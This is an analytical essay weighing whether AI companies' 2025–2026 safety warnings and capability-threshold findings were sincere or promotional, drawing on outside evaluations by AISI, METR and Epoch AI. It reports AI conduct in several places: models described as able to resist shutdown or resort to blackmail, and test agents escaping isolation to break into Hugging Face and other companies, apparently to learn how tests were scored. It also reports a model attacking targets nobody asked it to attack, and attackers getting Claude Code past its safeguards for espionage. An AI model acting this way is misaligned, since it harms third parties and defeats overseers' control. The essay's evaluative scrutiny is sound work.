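The dispute with the Pentagon has hurt Anthropic more than its warnings alone have. In February 2026 Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to give the government permission for every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that an appeal panel upheld the label in September, and that the company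 has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic told investors that the fight could do it "significant reputational harm" however the case ends.

Accepting those losses is evidence of how Anthropic wants people to use its models, but much weaker evidence that Claude is as capable as the company says. A company could refuse on principle to build weapons and still overstate what its model can do.

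### How audiences react

Experiments on AI warnings have mostly measured fear. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with about 10,800 people. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. This weakens the common complaint that doom talk distracts from everyday harms. The study does not show whether reading that a particular model is dangerous makes people keener to buy it.

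Research on other products addresses that question more directly. Brad Bushman and Angela Stack (1996) found that warning labels made people more interested in violent television programmes. Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope (2013) showed people advertisements for products such as cigarettes, with or without a warning about side effects. The warning put people off when they expected to receive the product soon. When some time passed, or delivery was months away, the warning made the product more attractive, apparently because people thought less about the danger and remembered that the seller had been honest.

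In a placebo trial, Lieven Schenk, Tahmine Fadai and Christian Büchel (2024) tested whether a side effect makes a treatment seem stronger. They led volunteers to believe that a nasal spray could contain the painkiller fentanyl. None of the sprays did, but volunteers reported more relief after a spray that stung slightly than after one of plain salt water. The volunteers felt the side effect rather than just reading about it, so the result is only an analogy for AI. Business customers can try an AI model on their own work before they spend much on it, which television viewers and patients cannot easily do. A warning is therefore likely to matter most for models that customers are not allowed to try, and for investors, who rarely test any model.

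Investors seem to have taken at least one AI warning seriously. In late March 2026, Fortune reported on a leaked draft in which Anthropic described the cyber risks of the still unreleased Mythos as unprecedented. CNBC reported that shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and other security companies fell. Investors who thought the draft was empty advertising would have had little reason to sell. Those who sold may have expected Mythos to replace these companies' products, in which case the warning worked as a capability claim. One day's trading is weak evidence, since many things move share prices, and it doesn't show how much investors would pay for Anthropic.

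The length of Anthropic's risk list is a poor guide to how it affects buyers. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus, or about 28 per cent, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose very long lists of risks, so experienced fund managers may skim much of this material.

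### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic openly markets itself on safety. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News said that AI's enormous risk combined with its enormous potential was "in some ways" the company's main selling point, and that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how careful it is. The founders' letter to prospective shareholders made a capability claim and a warning together, saying that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself" and that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good.

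Safety also appears on the first page of the Anthropic prospectus, which links the company's legal form to its commitment to AI safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

Business customers usually mean something narrower by safety. A hospital wants software that protects patient records and gives few wrong answers, and it gains little directly from Anthropic's work on biological weapons risks. But a hospital cannot easily check how carefully a supplier works, and spending on distant dangers suggests that the supplier is also careful about nearer ones. In Spence's terms, the spending signals carefulness if a careless company would find it harder to justify.

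The same reputation can put customers off. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Some apparently already had, since The Information reported in a headline that Anthropic said the Defense Department's move had "killed deals". Anthropic also told investors that its models could "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail to keep operating. A bank's risk officer who reads that may limit what Claude can do on the bank's systems, or choose a supplier that has not mentioned the problem, even if that supplier's models behave the same way.

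Anthropic's reputation also depends on its rivals. The company told investors that a serious accident with any frontier AI could bring public anger and sweeping regulation, even if its own models caused no harm. Customers who had chosen Claude as the careful option might then stop using AI altogether. Anthropic also cannot promise to cover the damage from a catastrophe it caused because, it says, the whole insurance industry may be too small to insure against one.

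## Warnings that could later be checked

Outsiders can test some warnings once they can use the model themselves or see what attackers do with it. OpenAI issued an early warning of this kind in 2019. Three of its seven authors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 8 million web pages. Given an opening passage, it could continue with a page or more of fairly coherent text. OpenAI released a version about 8 per cent of the full size and held back the full model. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam.

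OpenAI called its decision to hold back GPT-2 an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could rebuild the model. Even on subjects common in its training data, GPT-2 produced reasonable text only about half the time. Holding it back cost OpenAI little money, because the company was publishing research and had no product to sell. The announcement also invited readers to apply for jobs.

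Some researchers called OpenAI's decision to initially withhold the full GPT-2 model a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The digital rights group EFF criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who built and published his own copy of GPT-2, argued that secrecy slowed work on detecting fake text more than it slowed copying. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, liked the idea of a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

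OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By August five other groups had reproduced it, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers took GPT-2's articles for real news nearly as often as they did New York Times articles. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. The model could therefore do what OpenAI feared, but by November the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

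It is hard to prove that withholding a model was unnecessary, because a model that nobody can obtain does no harm. GPT-2 comes fairly close to a proper test, since people could use Cohen's copy and the half-sized official version for months before the full release. People also rated the full version's text only slightly more credible than the half-sized version's, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. OpenAI said that it could not know of every misuse.

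The decision had more influence as a precedent. According to a later OpenAI timeline, Hugging Face and the team behind a similar model called Grover also withheld their largest versions within months. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said AI researchers would need examples of how to handle high-stakes work and had to create them.

### The espionage campaign

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025), Anthropic reported that a group of hackers had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people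 made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

By publishing this, Anthropic admitted that attackers had got past Claude's safeguards, which is awkward for a company that markets itself as careful. It also advised security teams to use AI for defence and said that its own investigators had relied heavily on Claude. Readers could come away more afraid of Claude or more interested in buying it.

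Many security specialists were unimpressed. Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and a consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Their main complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that the US government's cybersecurity agency does publish such traces for Chinese espionage. Jen Easterly, the agency's former head, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up and how often people had to step in.

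Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered some of these questions in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with companies and research labs that have agreements with it. He said people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. A person reviewed Claude's findings before Claude went on to the next step. Klein thought the work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

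If one person with Claude did the work of ten, AI did nine-tenths of it, which matches the top of Anthropic's range. That calculation leaves out the time people spent building the software. Like the share of code that AI writes, it measures the volume of work rather than its difficulty.

The next day, Anthropic corrected its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second. It changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate hundreds of times lower. It had disclosed from the start that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. Murray thought such errors might explain why so few of the attacks succeeded.

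Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker could watch them, and suggested that they wanted attention. The hackers may instead have wanted the better tool. Google found that some underground hacking services that claimed to run their own models actually relied on commercial ones.

Outsiders cannot confirm the campaign from what Anthropic published, although the company repeated the basic facts to investors in its prospectus, according to NDTV Profit. Evidence from other companies suggests that Anthropic was right about the direction of change. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* reports that in early 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal with little skill used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 poorly secured network devices in over 55 countries.

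In February 2026, Google saw no widespread use of AI agents by attackers, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. By September, Google's investigators had traced a campaign in which AI agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Google still had not seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target. Google also sells AI, and one security executive dismissed its February findings as publicity for its own technology.

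### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

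Anthropic described some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a document. When the document is published, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April. Publishing the hashes would have been unwise if Anthropic expected its claims to prove false.

Anthropic offered Mythos to eleven partner organisations and more than forty others instead of selling it generally. It included up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. At customer prices, the free use equals less than half a day of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate. Participants would pay after using up the credits. Four of the partners (Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) later bought Anthropic shares in the November private placement. They also supply Anthropic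 with computing or chips, so their purchases do not show that early access persuaded them to invest, but the restricted release did give some of the world's largest technology buyers access to the model.

The warning soon reached Congress. On 4 June Andy Ogles, who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, opened a hearing by saying that the most advanced of the new models "was judged too dangerous to release publicly" (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He did not say that the model's maker had made this judgement.

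By then the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested Mythos Preview with access that Anthropic provided. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

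In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. That is weak evidence of improvement, because with so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. Stronger evidence is that the newer version also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

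AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and its tests did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came with no comparable warning, finished the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the original Mythos.

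Sceptics used comparisons like that one to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated finding flaws from exploiting them, two skills that Anthropic had claimed together. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index that mostly measures exploitation. On that index, Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Some early comparisons had found the two models level because they used an earlier version of Mythos, or tests on which both scored near the maximum.

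The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic was paying for a great deal of searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE said that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This weakens the claim that Mythos was a leap, but it doesn't show that small models could replace Mythos, because recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is much easier than searching a whole operating system for one.

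Curl, a widely used and heavily audited data-transfer program, was a harder test for Mythos. Its maintainers had already scanned the code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was clearly better at exploiting flaws and raised fewer false alarms, but that its advantage in finding flaws remained uncertain.

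### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking in its safety framework. It halted internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating, and said only a small group of testers would have access to its full hacking abilities.

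Two days later OpenAI began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. In the launch post it also claimed that Astra led the field in cybersecurity, so it was advertising an ability that most buyers could not use. OpenAI gave up some sales to security firms, but it launched less than four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI held GPT-2 back for nine months, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model that refuses to search for software flaws, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Companies have learned to block the dangerous functions and sell the rest, which is sensible engineering. It also means they give up less by issuing a warning, so a listener should give less weight to the restriction itself and more to outside tests.

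AISI provided one such test on 28 September, using a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The model attacked simulated targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The result supports OpenAI's decision to restrict the model, but customers use it with the filters on, and a simulation cannot show how an attack on a defended network would go.

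In September, the prominent sceptic Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. He could be right about that even if the hacking warning is correct.

### The essays about pace

Anthropic's two best-known warnings in 2026 were about the speed of progress rather than a particular model. In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Favaro and Clark supported a pause on AI development only if several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, thought such an agreement was unlikely when several companies were about to sell shares. Favaro and Clark's essay therefore committed Anthropic to very little. Four months before it was published, the company had dropped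 its promise never to train a model without adequate safeguards, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, went a little further. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk posted "Dario is right", but his post did not commit SpaceX to anything.

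Both essays drew suspicion mainly because of their dates. The first came three days after Anthropic announced its draft S-1, and the second about two months before the share sale. Anthropic's notice of the draft did not describe what Claude can do, but the first essay, published in June, described Claude's abilities at length almost five months before investors could read the prospectus.

A date close to a share sale is weaker evidence than it looks, because busy companies have many dates. Suppose a company issues six major warnings a year and makes four big financial announcements, and that any warning within a week of an announcement looks suspicious. The suspicious periods cover about 60 days of the year. If the company chose the dates of its warnings at random, the chance that at least one would look suspicious is

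1 − (305 / 365)⁶ = 66 per cent.

The June essay also used figures from May, so Anthropic could hardly have published it in that form before the draft S-1. Anthropic chose which figures to use and could have waited to publish, but the date alone does not show that it timed the essay with investors in mind. Internal messages about when to publish would be much better evidence.

Amodei and Clark had signed the GPT-2 warning seven years earlier, when they had no shares to sell to the public, which counts against the idea that they invented their fears for the offering. Existing shareholders also sold only about 24 million of the 980 million shares offered, for some $2 billion, and the rest were new, according to Hindustan Times. They still gained from a high price, because it set the value of the shares they kept.

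Amodei's September essay called for a slower pace nine days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, which, according to Mowshowitz, was hurting Claude's sales. A competitor might suspect a commercial motive, but Altman agreed with Amodei even though he had more to lose from a slowdown at that moment.

### What the companies held back in 2026

The companies stopped some work in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training on models it was preparing for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

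After an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Days later, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authority. Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, and Google at first restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon.

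Outsiders cannot estimate what most of these decisions cost the companies. During a two-week pause, a company can use its chips for other work. The shelved release probably cost OpenAI more, although the weak debut of GPT-6.2 may explain most of why the company's sales stalled that autumn. By September OpenAI also faced a Senate inquiry, and continuing unchanged could have brought heavier penalties than a pause. The pauses are therefore good evidence that the companies saw a real problem, but weaker evidence of how much profit they would give up without outside scrutiny.

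In the summer, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 temporarily over alleged weaknesses that could let users get round the model's limits on hacking. Anthropic replied that the problems were not serious, according to stol.it's *Anthropic wirft chinesischem Konzern Kopier-Attacke vor*. It may have been right about those weaknesses. But Anthropic warned about hacking when it controlled the release and played down the danger when a government forced a withdrawal, so there is reason to check both statements.

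### When agents reached real systems

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills. News coverage at the end of July described two agents. In August, after an investigation, METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

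Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three companies (Zimmermann, 2026, *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*). The incidents went back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency, and in one case malicious software from the model Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites during the summer.

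These incidents are hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings were only publicity. Models broke into real organisations' systems using the skill their makers had warned about. The victim, not OpenAI, made the first break-in public. Anthropic disclosed its own failures while the SEC was reviewing its share offering, although it would probably have had to tell investors eventually.

The incidents also reflect badly on the companies' control of their models. Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from the public in April, but did not discover until the summer that models in its own tests had been entering other companies' systems since that month.

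The break-ins offer less support for warnings about AI with plans of its own. They happened during tests in which the companies had assigned the agents hacking tasks. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. Ignoring the boundaries of a task to get a better score is a serious safety problem, but it is not evidence of hostile aims.

### How the warnings turned out

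| Warning | What the company gave up | Main criticism at the time | What outsiders found later | Borne out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could mass-produce deceptive text (OpenAI, 2019) | Nine months' delay in publishing the full model | Publicity stunt; easy to copy | Convincing text, but no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | No |
| AI ran most of a spying campaign (Anthropic, 2025) | An admission that attackers got past its safeguards | No public evidence; people did the hardest part | Nobody could confirm the campaign; by September 2026 Google saw largely automated theft, but no full autonomy | In part |
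| Mythos Preview is too dangerous for general release (Anthropic, April 2026) | General sales of the model; up to $100 million in free use | Small models can do similar work | AISI confirmed attacks on undefended networks; the gain in finding flaws is unclear | Yes |
| Astra may be critically dangerous at hacking (OpenAI, August 2026) | Most customers' access to its hacking abilities | Sceptics mainly disputed OpenAI's other claims for Astra | AISI saw attacks that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs | In part |
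| AI may soon build its own successors (Anthropic, June 2026) | Almost nothing; a pause only if rivals joined | Timed for the share offering | METR found progress at Anthropic about twice as fast; people still direct the research | In part |
| The industry must slow down (Amodei, September 2026) | Agreement to host outside evaluators | Timed for the share offering | Agents kept exceeding their limits; no clear sign that progress is speeding up across the industry | In part |

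By this count, outside evidence fully confirmed one warning, partly confirmed four, and did not confirm one. The count depends on how strictly one reads each warning. GPT-2 counts as a "no" because outside evidence did not confirm the misuse OpenAI feared when it withheld the model, although OpenAI was right that the model could write convincing fake news. Mythos Preview counts as a "yes" because AISI confirmed the ability to attack software that led Anthropic to restrict it. Anyone who also requires proof of a leap in finding flaws would move it to "in part", leaving no fully confirmed warning in the table.

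## Capability thresholds and the reason to understate

A company can win attention and customers by warning in an essay that its model is dangerous. Reaching the same conclusion under its own safety framework brings extra work and expense. A model that has reached a capability threshold needs stronger security, closer monitoring and sometimes a delay, while a model just short of the threshold requires no changes. The company therefore has a reason to find that its model falls short, and it makes that decision itself.

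A company can lean towards understating its model's capabilities without being dishonest. Suppose that safeguards cost $1 billion and would prevent $5 billion of harm if the model is past the threshold. They are worth the money if the chance that the model is past the threshold is above 20 per cent. But if most of the harm would fall on other people, and lawsuits and lost sales would cost the company only $2 billion, the safeguards are worth the money to the company only if that chance is above 50 per cent. When the chance is between 20 and 50 per cent, a company that counts only its own losses will go without safeguards that the public would want.

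### The threshold for AI research

AI research is the best-documented case, because Anthropic publishes detailed rules for it and let outsiders check one of its findings. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's models reach the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. They also reach it if AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration", which the company's prospectus calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Dramatic acceleration has two conditions:

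- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to advance at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing or higher general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

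Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. A company that doubles the rate must therefore achieve a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity is much easier, and Anthropic states that it does not count as doubling the rate.

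Anthropic has reworded this definition twice since February 2026, when the definition referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers thought that doubling researchers' productivity would be enough. In April, Anthropic (2026) ruled out that reading and called the change a clarification. In July, it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count either, even if the pace would be far lower without AI. It reasoned that other forces might keep offsetting AI's gains, so the trend would continue rather than accelerate.

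Both changes are defensible, because the danger comes from models improving faster than people can make them safe, and more productive researchers are not dangerous in themselves. But both also made the threshold harder to reach. Kwa estimates that Anthropic's researchers have become about 2.5 times as productive, which would have crossed the threshold under the reading that Anthropic rejected. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

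### From evidence to signature

Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy relied on tests specified in advance. Since then, its staff have had to argue from all the available evidence that a model is far enough from a threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Sometimes staff compare the model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, argues that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.

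Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold becomes harder as the model gets closer to it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force, which was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release but thought that the process was "breaking down". Despite its finding, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, similar to the one it would have had to publish if the model had crossed the threshold.

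Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the threshold for entry-level research. The remaining threshold for AI research requires a model to replace the whole research staff or double the pace of research, both of which are much further off. But the new policy also requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, and sets a separate threshold for models that could do serious sabotage from inside an AI company.

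Anthropic's specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. After deciding, they inform the board and the trust that elects most of its members. The report needs both bodies' approval only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

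Anthropic has promised an outside review only if it concludes that a model crosses the threshold for AI research and the public version of the report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. A finding of "not crossed" therefore spares Anthropic both the safeguards and the compulsory review, although doubtful findings most need checking.

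### The finding that METR checked

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI less than doubled the speed of research. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company invited METR to examine that claim. METR also read the private version, which was less certain. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was just below a factor of 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company had also written that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

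METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the danger is still low.

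Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which was the most important part because the estimate was so close to the threshold. METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date that the Risk Report covered. By then Anthropic had also reported no sustained twofold acceleration in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. Requiring the acceleration to be sustained is reasonable when the data are noisy, but it also lets a company wait for more results, whereas the policy's definition counts a doubling that Anthropic merely expects.

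METR's separate assessment does not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's first condition requires progress to be twice as fast as both the earlier record and the pace it would expect without AI. METR put Anthropic's pace in October at about twice the earlier one but, by its guess of how much of the gain came from AI, only about 1.74 times what it would have been without AI. On METR's central figures, Anthropic meets the first comparison but not the second.

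The uncertainty is large compared with the gap. If we treat METR's benchmark result of 1.9, with its interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as a probability distribution, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true pace had more than doubled. In the invented example above, that is high enough for the public to want safeguards but too low for the company to pay for them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own views, according to 世界新聞網's *曾喊話產業「放慢腳步」 Anthropic系統開發速度躍去年兩倍*.

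### What investors read

Anthropic's first public filing, on 26 October, warned in general terms that using AI to build more capable AI could create serious safety risks, and named the Responsible Scaling Policy as its means of managing them. The 2 November amendment added a more specific statement that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicate that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

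凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) gives the rest of the new passage in Chinese. Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to notice large increases in its research speed in time, and that this could happen again. It said that no existing model had crossed the threshold, but that it was still evaluating the data. It also said that it did not intend to let Claude design and improve frontier models without effective human oversight, even if that became possible, and that it was considering policy changes to keep people in control.

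The two filings are a week apart, and Anthropic's research cannot have changed much in that time. Rijo describes the amendment as mainly an update of the accounts, so there is no sign that the SEC asked for the new warning. METR's findings came out three days later. Anthropic had the right to redact them, so it knew what was coming, and its lawyers would not have wanted buyers to learn from METR what the prospectus had left out. This explanation for the new warning is inferred from the dates, but it fits the admission about past failures, which is close to METR's criticism of the August report.

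The phrase "may imminently meet" is convenient for a company that is selling shares. Investors hear that the self-improvement they hope for is close, but Anthropic does not yet have to apply the safeguards that come with it. 凤凰网 notes that sceptics could read the passage as promotion, though it thought the warning should be taken seriously. Because Anthropic's definition counts an expected doubling as meeting the threshold, the company can say it has not met the threshold only while it thinks a doubling is possible but does not expect one.

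The same prospectus contains the claim that code per engineer had risen more than 45-fold. According to Business Standard, Anthropic also told investors that its internal use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development". These statements and the finding of "not crossed" can all be true, because they measure different things:

| What is measured | Estimate for Anthropic in 2026 | Has it doubled? |
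|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 45 | Yes, many times over |
| Productivity of each researcher | About 2.5 (Kwa) | Yes |
| Pace of progress, compared with the earlier record | About 2 (METR) | On the line |
| Pace of progress, compared with the pace expected without AI | 1.74, calculated from METR's estimates | Not quite |

Anthropic's threshold uses the last two rows, but the company gave investors the first. The statements conflict if a reader takes the 45-fold figure at face value, because under Kwa's formulas research would be running about 2.8 times as fast, well past the threshold. So either most of the extra code does little for research, as Anthropic's own caveats about lines of code suggest, or the company had already passed the threshold when it told investors that it had not. The first explanation is much more likely, but it would make the figure weak evidence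 of Anthropic's lead over its rivals.

The position may have changed within weeks. As Anthropic's shares were about to start trading, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair Max Tegmark accused Anthropic of racing towards AI that builds itself. This is weak evidence, because Techkoll uses AI to write its articles and worked from the newspaper's headline and opening lines. If the activated part was the one on AI research, "imminently" meant about two weeks.

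### Caution without proof

Companies sometimes treat a model as having reached a threshold when they are unsure that it has. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks by itself, and treated it as High for biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI switched on the safeguards for High models, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it did the same for hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, again without proof that the model had reached the level. Anthropic had already applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before deciding whether the model needed them.

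These decisions went against the incentive to understate and deserve some credit for that, but they were also fairly easy to make. By assuming that a model could help a novice make a weapon, a company avoids the long and expensive trials needed to show that it can't. The safeguards are mostly filters that refuse certain requests, which annoys some biologists and security specialists but leaves nearly all customers unaffected. A High rating for hacking may even attract buyers, since it suggests that the model is good at finding faults in software. GPT-6 Astra's later Critical rating disrupted OpenAI more, because the company had to halt some of its own work.

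Precautions in AI research slow the company's own work, which may be why companies were readier to assume the worst about biology and hacking than about self-improvement. Anthropic announced such a precaution on 30 November 2026. Amodei said the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the next ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay.

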